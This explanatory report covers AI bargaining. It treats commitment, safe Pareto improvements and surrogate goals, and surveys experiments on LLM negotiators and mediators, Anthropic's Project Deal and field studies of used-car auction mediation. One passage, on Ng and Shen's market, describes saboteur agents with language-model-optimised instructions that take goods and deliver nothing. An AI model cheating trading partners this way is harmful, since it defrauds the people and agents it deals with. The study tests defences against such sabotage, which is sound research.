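*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) treats preparation for talks as a series of moves instead of a single choice. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

In the first phase of the model, each AI system can commit itself to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways, such as thinking longer. This phase ends when each system knows which program the other has committed to. In the second phase, the programs state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If they do not reach compatible demands, they carry out those plans.

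What one program demands can depend on how the other would behave. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. It would take the whole $100 from a program that it can prove would give in, settle for $50 with one that insists on half, and fight one committed to $70.

Timing can still cause a conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but that promise might encourage the other to demand more.

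Closing a channel is one way to resist this sort of pressure. Bob has no reason to commit to a high demand only to influence Alice if she can't find out about it. The danger is that Bob may reason the same way and stop listening too. DiGiovanni mentions a trusted third-party server as one possible channel. A neutral mediator could run it and deliver both sides' commitments at the same time, so that neither side gains by committing first.

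DiGiovanni also lists a partial commitment that a developer could make for all its customers by writing strong norms of impartiality or symmetry in bargaining into an auditable model specification. This document sets out how the developer wants its model to behave. A symmetry norm might forbid the model from insisting on a division it would reject if the roles were reversed. If the buyer could confirm that the seller's model followed such a norm, he would have less reason to fear a demand for $90.

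Such a norm would deal with the problem before any principal hired a representative. But auditors would have to check the model's behaviour as well as the document, and a principal might get around the norm by giving private instructions or choosing another developer's model. Two models could also follow the norm but apply it differently, with one treating symmetry as equal money and the other as equal utility.

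DiGiovanni's model doesn't represent developers' own strategic choices, so it can't show whether a developer would want to adopt the norm. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It covers only two systems at a time, so it leaves out any reputation for stubbornness that a system might carry between negotiations.

### Making failure less harmful

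Principals can also keep their tough representatives and reduce what they lose when the talks fail. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how representatives play that leaves no principal worse off than under the original play, whatever that play would have been. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it.

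By default, each commission will raise an army, since a country without one could be invaded. If both claim the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army but to treat a clash of claims as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.

| Commissions' decisions | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions are told to act on | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
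|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first claims | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the commissions should make the same decisions as before because they face the same payoffs. The proof assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. If each commission claimed the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often the commissions will clash, because the change can't hurt them.

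The new instructions don't change a lopsided result. If the first country's commission is known for never backing down and the second's gives way, the first country still gets 2 and the second gets 0.

The countries need some way to trust each other's instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can later check against what happened. One is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

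A principal can also give its representative a surrogate goal, which is a new goal such as keeping a worthless token intact. The principal makes the representative as willing to concede to threats against the token as to threats against what the principal cares about. If the token is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten the token instead, and carrying out the threat will not harm the principal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016.

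### Why leave the demands alone?

DiGiovanni sees preserving each side's demands as a strength of these changes. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, which even advanced AI systems might fail to do. A change that led one side to demand more would make conflict more likely, and one that led a side to demand less would make that side easier to exploit. The tougher side also has little reason to refuse a change that lets it keep its advantage.

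This argument is most convincing when failure would be a disaster. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé and colleagues, describes two nations dividing a territory worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Each could offer in advance to replace the war with a less harmful outcome, without changing its demands. The offer changes nothing if the talks succeed and leaves both nations better off if they fail.

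In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) prove that, under mild conditions on what players believe about each other, each player will prefer to make offers of this kind. The offers guarantee that neither side does worse than in the efficient agreement it likes least. For the two nations, that means neither does worse than if it had given up the whole territory. The method can't guarantee more than this minimum, and the proof requires that each side can read the other's program.

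In the bicycle sale, the guarantee is worth nothing, because a side that gives away the whole $100 gets zero, the same as if the talks fail. The method could help if a failed negotiation led to a lawsuit, but it wouldn't change a $90 to $10 split.

Making failure less harmful can also encourage principals to send tougher representatives. In the earlier choice between a flexible system and one committed to $90, suppose a mediator arranges for each side to get $5 whenever two committed systems clash. If the principals know this when they choose, the probability of sending the committed system rises from 80% to 89% in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy. Each principal then expects about $14.40 instead of $18, because clashes become more common and the $5 payments don't make up for the loss.

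DiGiovanni therefore wants each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. A stricter condition is that each side make the demands it would have made if it had known about the refusal beforehand. A system that demands 60% whether or not its opponent takes part meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that a clash would be costly. Which condition is needed is still an open question. Either would be hard to check because it depends on what a principal would have done in other circumstances.

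The two sides might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. A neutral third party could choose for them. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a third party that decides which game a group of agents will play. The third party compares games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond, so it doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. It can choose based on the players' shared preferences, one player's interests or its own preferences, which could include equal shares.

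## Controlled experiments

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible bargainers imitate committed ones whenever they benefit from it. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this on people in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*. They ran laboratory sessions that included obstinate players and watched how the other players bargained.

Subjects did copy the obstinate players' demands. Some also seemed to give way in advance by opening with a demand low enough to fit the obstinate one. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's representative would do this by asking for only $10 because some sellers are known to insist on $90. Such a deal closes at once, so looking only at standoffs would miss the effect of stubbornness on the price.

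The subjects also made aggressive demands more often and took longer to settle than the model predicts. A mediator might therefore save people more money than Fanning's examples suggest. But his procedures depend on flexible bargainers judging correctly how long to hold out, and these subjects seem to have held out too long.

### Stronger and weaker representatives

Experiments with AI representatives have mostly varied how capable the representatives are, not how stubborn. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises one of these experiments, *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which AI systems bargained for both buyers and sellers. Buyers with the weaker system paid about 2% more than when the two systems were equally capable. Sellers with the weaker system lost up to 14% of their profit.

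These figures don't show that sellers suffer more, because the 14% is a maximum and a share of profit, while the 2% is typical and a share of the whole price. A small difference in price can greatly change how the two sides divide the surplus. If a buyer pays $459 for the bicycle instead of $450, which is 2% more, his gain falls from $50 to $41, a loss of 18%.

As with Anthropic's office market, the prices alone don't show whether a representative was skilled or refused to concede. The summary also describes a representative that was too willing to concede. Its buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and it bought one for $900. A mediator that counts agreements would count this as a success, although the buyer would have preferred no deal.

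In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put people and AI systems in the same negotiation. They had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade.

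In each game, all three players could get one kind of help from an AI system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a representative made the move for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn. The largest share of players (44%) preferred the adviser and 19% preferred the representative, but only access to the representative significantly raised a group's total gains.

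The AI system's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own proposals in every game. But when the system acted as an adviser or coach, players often changed or ignored its suggestions, and their trades resembled those people make unaided. Forethought's mediator could lose value in the same way because it leaves the final decision to the principals, though a principal with a veto wouldn't have bought the $900 phone.

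Players who made their own moves also earned 21.6% more surplus when others in the group used representatives. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the representatives improved the trades on offer instead of exploiting the people they faced. The evidence that people who used representatives gained is weaker, and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive.

This is encouraging, but the game gives a stubborn player little chance to gain by holding out. A player who turns down a swap in the hope of better terms may lose it to the third player, whereas the seller of the bicycle faces only one buyer. All the representatives also ran on the same system, so none was tougher by design. The group's total also doesn't show how the gains were divided among the players.

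### Rules that models may not play by

The rules that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied give each side a reason to be honest, but they help only if representatives respond to that reason. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests whether two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, respond to it. Each model went through 30 trials of each condition.

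One test was a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value the item at $40, $65 and $90. If each bids her true value, the third wins and pays $65. Bidding $80 wouldn't lower her price, and bidding less than $65 would lose her the item, so she can't do better than bidding $90.

With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. The winning bid exactly matched the bidder's true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models.

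The false bids did no harm here because the bidders' values were far apart. A bid of 75 still beats 65, but it would have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80. Errors of this size would matter more with a mediator that splits the difference. If the seller of the bicycle overstated her limit by $15, even through carelessness, she would receive an extra $7.50.

The other main test was a negotiation over 100 units each of two goods, A and B. The first side valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second side had the opposite values. If each side takes all of the good it prefers, they score 200 each, for the maximum combined score of 400. If they split both goods evenly, they score 150 each, or 75% of that maximum.

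When the models chatted freely, their agreements reached about 75% or 76% of the maximum on average, about what an even split of everything would achieve. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84% for Llama 4 Scout but made almost no difference for Llama 3.1. All negotiations in the fixed format ended in agreement, compared with 90% and 93% of the free chats. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts of Llama 3.1's three failures and found that in two of them the models had reached an agreement that the software missed.

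A higher total can still leave one side worse off. If the first side gets all of A and half of B, it scores 250 and the second side scores 100. Their total is 87.5% of the maximum, which is higher than under an even split, but the second side scores a third less than it would under that split. Albayaydh and Zhao report the totals but not each side's share.

They also propose software that checks each message against the rules before passing it on. With this check, the results varied less from trial to trial, especially for Llama 3.1. But one of the proposed rules would favour a stubborn side. It applies to both sides and requires a representative that concedes twice in a row to give a reason. The software also marks single concessions as possible mistakes. If the buyer's representative raises its offer from $410 to $420 and then to $430, it has to explain why, while the seller's can repeat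 $490 without explanation.

These results are preliminary. Albayaydh and Zhao tested only two models, both from one developer, and they found and fixed several errors in how their software read the models' answers. In a third test, three representatives had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and did so in only one of 24 attempts.

### AI mediators and human novices

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, added a mediator and compared an AI system with people. In their scenario, a buyer believes an online shop sent him the wrong basketball jersey for his sick nephew. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they argue over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

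GPT-4o always played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller. Of the disputes, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 59 had none. The human mediators were 50 online workers without professional training. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini decided when to step in and GPT-5 wrote the message. Both kinds of mediator could see how the buyer and the seller had each spread 100 points over the issues.

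The talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Differences of this size would arise by chance more than half the time if mediation had no effect. So the experiment gives no good evidence that either kind of mediator led to more deals.

The AI mediator calmed people down. Hale and Gratch had another model rate the emotion in each message, and sellers' anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1 after the AI mediator spoke. They did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. This calming could also affect how the gains are divided. Hale and Gratch note that a show of anger can win concessions in ordinary deal-making, so a mediator that calms the argument might take a tactic away from the tougher side, though they did not test this.

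The AI mediator also suggested trades far more often, after 38% of the parties' messages compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators' suggestions tended to be vague appeals to compromise. A typical AI message offered a choice between two packages, such as either an apology and a 20% store credit or a return for a full refund with neutral reviews.

Such packages should help most when the buyer and seller care about different things. As the scope for such trades grew, sellers' scores rose more steeply with AI mediation than with human mediation. The difference was not statistically significant for buyers, and for the sum of the two scores it fell just short of the usual threshold.

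The results don't show that the AI mediator favoured sellers. The estimated effects were 0.39 for sellers and 0.27 for buyers, which are close given the sample size. One can be statistically significant and the other not, even if they don't reliably differ. The scores also counted every failed negotiation as zero, so they reflect both how often negotiations succeeded and how good the resulting deals were. The experiment compared AI mediators with human ones, so it doesn't show how sellers would have scored without a mediator. The buyer and the AI mediator both ran on OpenAI's models, so the buyer may have accepted the mediator's suggestions more readily than a person would.

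Even a mediator that succeeds in raising the joint score may be taking sides over the division. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 16 to having the seller's review removed. The average seller gave about 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the buyer's review removed. Suppose both withdraw their reviews and nobody apologises:

| | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund | 44.5 | 49.5 | 94 |
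| Full refund | 73 | 30 | 103 |

To maximise the total, a mediator should push for the full refund, which lowers the average seller's score by nearly 20 points. Hale and Gratch gave their human mediators a reason to do this by tying their bonus to how much of the possible joint gain the parties achieved. The mediators had no stake in who got the gain, but maximising the total favours the side that concentrates its points on one issue.

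### Agreement as a score

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing mediation between stubborn AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in six negotiations from Harvard Law School's training materials, such as one between a drug company and a health insurer. Each negotiation involved several parties and topics. In some runs, the parties were told to compete, which meant taking firm positions and putting their own interests first. In others, they were told to be accommodating or to avoid difficult topics, or were given no particular style.

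Liu and colleagues compared negotiations with no mediator, a basic mediator, and a mediator that looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and poor communication before choosing how to respond. They ran 30 conversations for each combination. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored how far the parties agreed, and the table shows how much the score rose, in percentage points.

| Parties' style | No mediator | Basic mediator | More sophisticated mediator |
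|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more sophisticated mediator helped most in relative terms when the parties were competing. When the parties were avoiding the hard topics, both mediators did worse than having no mediator, perhaps because the mediators interrupted parties who were already making progress on the easy topics.

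GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of individual interventions, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement improved afterwards. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. A good intervention may reveal a hidden disagreement, which temporarily lowers the agreement score, and competing parties often rejected even the best suggestions. Fanning's theory would predict such rejections when a mediator can only make suggestions.

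The agreement score is a poor measure of how the gains are divided, though. If the buyer's representative gives in and accepts $490 for the bicycle, the two sides agree as completely as they would at $450. A mediator could even raise the score by concentrating on whichever side is easier to persuade. The experiment also never set a firm party against a soft one, because all the parties in each negotiation had the same style. Unlike committed types, the competing parties were free to change their positions.

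### A mediator that makes the move

Two other studies use the word "mediator" differently. Each party decides whether to let the mediator choose an action for them, rather than receiving a suggested split from it. Everyone knows in advance what it will do in each case.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player is better off defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a mediator offers to choose the players' moves for them. It will cooperate for both if both accept, but if only one accepts, it will defect for that player. If one player accepts, the other gets 2 points by also accepting and at most 1 by refusing.

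*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Each model proposed a plan for the mediator. The models then voted, each approving any number of plans, and the mediator used the winning plan. *CoopEval* also tested repeated play, reputation systems, and contracts in which players agree to pay each other for choosing certain actions.

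On a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when left alone. Repeated play raised this to 0.59, the mediator to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | With mediator | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
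| Gemini 3 Flash (no reasoning) | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Contracts produced more in total than the mediator did, but divided it less evenly among the four strongest models. With contracts, both versions of Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have paid them, which is possible only if others earned less, and Claude was sometimes too generous. The four models' earnings were closer together with the mediator, which moved no money between players. The margins of error are wide, particularly for Claude with contracts. The results are also averages over many opponents, so they don't show how any one pair divided its gains.

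Weaker models also need to recognise when the mediator is useful. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o identified handing over its move as the best choice but still chose at random, to stay unpredictable. In a simulation where models that scored badly gradually dropped out, the average score with the mediator rose from 0.70 to 1.

In all four games, full cooperation gives every player the same payoff, so nobody has to argue about who should get more. The bicycle sale is harder because the two sides must also divide the gain. Suppose the mediator plans to sell at $450 if both sides delegate to it, and to hold out for a $50 gain for the delegating side if only one does. A flexible principal can't get more than $50 by staying out, so the plan protects the other side from bluffs. But if a representative committed to $90 stays out, there is no deal.

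Tewolde and colleagues also prove that a mediator of this kind can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. In the Nash demand game, one equilibrium leaves both sides with nothing. A plan that gives the seller $90 and the buyer $10 is better for both, so the mediator can support that too. The two sides then compete over which plan the mediator uses.

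Approval voting may even help the stubborn side in that contest. Suppose the seller's representative proposes $490 and approves only its own plan. If the buyer's representative proposes $450 but approves both plans because either is better than no sale, the seller's plan wins by two votes to one. If the buyer's representative also approves only its own plan, the vote ties and is settled at random. Approval voting works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the models all favor much the same plan.

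### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, placed this kind of mediator in a simulated market. Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods but needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 for each unit of a needed good it consumed. An agent that made two units, swapped them for one of each needed good, and consumed both therefore gained 4 points in a round.

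Agents bartered with their neighbours and could cheat by taking the goods offered and delivering nothing. At the start, they voted on a mediator's design. They could then hand individual trades to the mediator, which, depending on its design, would carry them out on the original terms, adjust them by splitting the difference, or cancel them.

Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds while gradually adding up to 16 saboteurs. The market with the mediator withstood the sabotage best. They then used language models to repeatedly improve the saboteurs' instructions. The most effective version cut the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but the market kept operating.

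The mediator protected agents from theft but not from bad terms. In this market, a trade is "fair" if both sides deliver what the proposer asked for. If an agent offers one unit and asks for three, and a neighbour with few alternatives accepts, the mediator carries out the swap. Splitting the difference would reduce the imbalance but, as usual, would reward agents for asking for more. The study gives little idea of what would happen between a tough trader and a soft one, because all the ordinary agents used the same model and Ng and Shen judged the market by the gains of honest agents as a group.

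### One stubborn side

None of these experiments sets a stubborn AI representative against a flexible one and compares the division with and without a mediator. Embrey and colleagues included stubborn players but no mediator. Hale and Gratch included mediators but didn't vary how stubborn the parties were, and Liu and colleagues varied stubbornness only for all parties together.

A direct test could use the bicycle sale. The same language model would play both representatives, so that neither was more skilful. In some runs, software would block one of them from accepting less than $90 of the $100, because a model that was only instructed to be tough may soften halfway through a conversation. The other representative would be free to accept anything, and a small charge for each round of talks would make waiting expensive for both sides. The seller's and buyer's representatives would take turns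 being committed to the $90 minimum.

Each pairing would negotiate without a mediator, with a mediator that suggests a price, with a mediator that withholds some accepted deals as Fanning's does, and with an arbitrator. The experimenters would tell the representatives how common committed opponents were and vary that figure, since in theory a mediator's usefulness depends on it. They would also include pairs of flexible representatives to see whether they bluff.

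The results should include each side's average gain, with failed talks counted as zero, and how the successful deals divide the money. Suppose that without a mediator, 60% of negotiations end in a deal, always with $90 for the committed side and $10 for the flexible side. The committed side then averages $54 and the flexible side $6. If a mediator raises the share of deals to 90% on the same terms, the averages become $81 and $9. This would count as a success by most of the measures in the existing studies because both sides gain, but the gap between them grows from $48 to $72.

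The experiment also needs sellers with a real outside offer, because a mediator that always secured $50 for each side would give them too little, even though it would seem to have overcome stubbornness. To pass, a mediator would have to give these sellers more without also giving more to a seller whose representative was merely unable to concede.

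## Field evidence

Wholesale used-car auctions have produced one of the most detailed records of mediated bargaining over real goods. At these auctions, dealers, banks, leasing companies and rental firms sell cars to other dealers, and auction-house employees mediate by phone. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, analysed 78,950 such negotiations at six auction houses between 2006 and 2010.

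Each car first goes through an auction that lasts about 90 seconds. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, an employee phones the seller and reports the bid. The seller can accept it, name another price or quit. If the seller names a price, the employee phones the buyer, who has the same three choices, and the calls continue until someone accepts or quits. About 59% of these negotiations ended in a sale.

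### Which mediator takes the call

At the auction houses, each seller has a regular contact on the staff, who mediates for that seller when free. When the contact is busy, a colleague takes over, and on a hectic sale day nobody decides in advance which one. Assignment is therefore partly a matter of chance, but Larsen and colleagues found that the better mediators tended to get slightly easier cases, such as cars with a lower reserve price or a higher bid.

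Before adjusting for differences between cases, a mediator at the 25th percentile closed 41% of negotiations, while one at the 75th percentile closed 75%. To separate the mediators' influence from that of the cases, Larsen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each mediator raises or lowers the chance of a sale, controlling for the reserve price, the bid, the car's age, mileage, model and market value, the date, and the identities of the buyer and seller. In effect, this compares the same seller's results with different mediators on similar cars.

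The gap between the two percentiles was at least 22 percentage points in every version of the regression. *Mediation in Bargaining*, an earlier draft by Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2020), put it at 23. This means the better mediator would close about 22 more of every 100 similar negotiations. Both versions describe that mediator as 22% or 23% "more likely" to close a deal, but the figures are differences in percentage points.

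Some mediators will look better than others through luck alone. To see how much luck could explain, Larsen and colleagues randomly shuffled the outcomes among mediators 100 times, rerunning the regression each time. The shuffled data gave a gap of about 6 points, so most of the 22-point gap can't be luck. Part of that gap could still come from something the records leave out, such as a good relationship between a seller and the regular contact.

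Average prices, however, measured against each car's market value, varied no more between mediators than they did in the shuffled data. Larsen and colleagues conclude that mediators affect whether a sale happens but don't substantially change how the buyer and seller split the gain.

### Who gained from the extra sales

The first half of that conclusion is much better supported than the second. A mediator one standard deviation above the average was associated with prices about 4 percentage points higher, relative to market value. This could easily be noise, but a real effect of that size would add about $17 to the price of a $450 bicycle, enough to turn an even split of the $100 surplus into $67 and $33. In the 2020 draft, Larsen and colleagues said they couldn't rule out price differences of 17%, which would be most of that surplus.

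The mediators also had little room to affect the price. The auction had already produced a bid, and the average mediator's sales closed only about 2% above it. Two AI representatives that start with only their principals' instructions have a much wider range to negotiate over.

One side can get most of the benefit from additional deals even if the price never changes, as can happen when an arbitrator fixes the price in advance. Larsen and colleagues estimated each side's gains by combining the sales record of each group of mediators with earlier estimates of what buyers and sellers thought the cars were worth. In the 2021 version, the extra gains from better mediators appear to have gone mainly to the sellers.

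These estimates are less certain than the sales figures. For cars from fleets and leasing companies, the best third of mediators lost at most about $350 per negotiation compared with making every worthwhile sale. That is close to the best possible result under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. But the margins of error for good and bad mediators overlap, so the good ones may mostly have closed sales worth little to either side.

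How the best mediators closed deals is also relevant to how the gains are divided. In the first call, the seller hears the auction bid. With the best third of mediators, 67% of these calls ended in agreement, compared with 34% for the worst third. Buyers who received a counteroffer accepted it only 13% to 15% of the time, whoever was mediating. Chicago Booth's *In a Heated Negotiation?*, a summary from one of the universities involved, describes the best mediators as better at getting sellers to back down.

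So the better mediators got more deals largely because more sellers gave way immediately. This needn't have been bad for the sellers, since a reserve price isn't necessarily the least a seller would take, and many may have been glad to sell. But it shows that mediators can raise their success rate through one side's concessions.

When the seller refused the bid, talks continued 40% of the time with the best third of mediators and 64% of the time with the worst third. Larsen and colleagues suggest that good mediators may have the discipline to let some deals fail, as the theory requires. Another possible reason is that good mediators have already persuaded the easier sellers, so those who still refuse are further from a deal.

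### Tricks and habits

One car mediator told Larsen and colleagues about a successful call. The seller would accept $3,200, but the mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600. The buyer refused and offered $3,200. The mediator pretended to check, then told each side that the other had accepted its offer.

Both left thinking they had set the price. The lie protected the seller from a buyer who might have answered $3,200 with $2,800, but such a lie would be hard to build into an AI mediator. If the parties can inspect the program, the buyer will know that it adds $400 and subtract it. The mediator could protect the seller in much the same way without lying, by asking the buyer for an offer before revealing the seller's.

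The 2020 draft also measured how far each party moved towards the other. If a seller has asked for $6,000 and the buyer has offered $5,000, a new price of $5,500 closes half the gap, while repeating $6,000 closes none of it. Both responses were common among experienced traders, though they split the difference less often with better mediators. The draft doesn't report how much traders gained from either habit, so it can't show whether those who repeated their price ended up with more of the gain.

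The mediators weren't entirely neutral either. The auction house earns its fees when a car sells, an incentive of the kind Fanning's theory warns against, and it has a strong interest in keeping its large sellers. According to the 2020 draft, the best mediators did especially well on cars from sellers with low fees, who tend to be the house's most important clients. In the same draft, women mediators, identified by first name, closed deals at prices about 1.8 percentage points lower relative to the seller's reserve, which favoured buyers. This is some evidence that a mediator's identity affects how the gains are divided, though prices relative to market value showed no such gap.

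The study's largest limitation as a test of mediation is that every negotiation had a mediator. It compares good mediators with bad ones, so it can't show whether the buyers and sellers would have done better by phoning each other. Larsen and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from 1992 in which a third party made a sale less likely and raised the price, depending on its incentives and what it knew.

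### Stronger and weaker models in a real market

Project Deal, an office market whose results Anthropic published in April 2026, had the opposite design, with varied AI representatives and no mediator. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their representative to behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The representatives then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone.

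Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Employees exchanged the goods as agreed in the real run, where every representative used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. The representatives in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The employees didn't know which run was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

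Anthropic compared prices for the same item depending on which model represented the buyer and which the seller. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The same item would therefore cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the $20 average price. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

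Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so Opus may have got better prices partly by finding keener buyers. A stricter comparison used only the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more.

In some cases, Opus's advantage seems to have come from its skill in choosing an opening price. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Holding out had little to do with Opus's higher price for the ruby.

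The evidence that people with the weaker model didn't notice comes from a survey. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference.

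### Instructions to be tough

Some employees told their representatives to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball offers. Another wanted his coworkers to think he was nice. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

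This result doesn't show that stubbornness fails. A representative told to bargain hard, unlike a committed one, can still give in. Both sides can also deal with someone else, which limits what either can gain by holding out. Controlling for asking prices may hide part of the effect, because naming a high price is one of the main ways to be aggressive. But people may ask more for better goods, so we shouldn't attribute the whole $6 to toughness.

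In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic repeated the exercise with books in six of its offices. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The AI representatives traded well, but the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the employees they represented. After a five-minute chat with an employee, a representative ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as the employee did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even with a fair formula, a mediator that relied on those rankings would have misjudged the employee's preference for about four pairs in ten.

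Neither project can show how a mediator would have affected the price gap between strong and weak models. Project Deal does show the gap that a mediator would have to correct. It also shows that the people losing money may not complain, in which case a mediator that waits for an objection would not help them.

A mediator that split the difference wouldn't help much, because this rewards the side with the bolder opening price. In one Project Deal sale, two Opus representatives reached the midpoint without a mediator. The seller's representative mentioned $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's offered $55, and they settled on $65. A mediator that knew what similar bikes usually sold for could do more for a seller whose representative asked too little, but it would have to give her more than her representative asked for.

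### Satisfaction and settlement

Studies of court mediation have often asked people whether they were satisfied with it. Larsen and colleagues report that Emery, Matthews and Wyer found in 1991 that mediation improved satisfaction in custody disputes. Project Deal gives some reason to be careful with this measure, since people may be equally satisfied with better and worse terms. An average can also hide a difference between the two sides, and the custody study's subtitle refers to "the differing views of mothers and fathers".

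Settlement rates avoid that problem but don't show what the terms were. Larsen and colleagues cite Dixon's 1996 study of international military disputes, which found that various forms of third-party involvement were associated with higher settlement rates. Governments may be more willing to accept a third party when they already want to settle, so third-party involvement may explain only part of the difference.

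### What mediators do about unequal parties

Professional mediators see inequalities that these figures don't show. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes and had worked for an average of nearly 14 years. The interviews show how mediators think about their work, but include no independent check on whether their methods made settlements fairer.

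The mediators can't impose anything, so they rely on trust, questions and persuasion. Thirteen of them described meeting each side separately. In private, a party can admit a weakness without losing face, and the mediator can ask awkward questions, such as whether the party could pay what it was offering. Such questions may get a flexible bargainer to drop a bluff, but they won't move a committed one.

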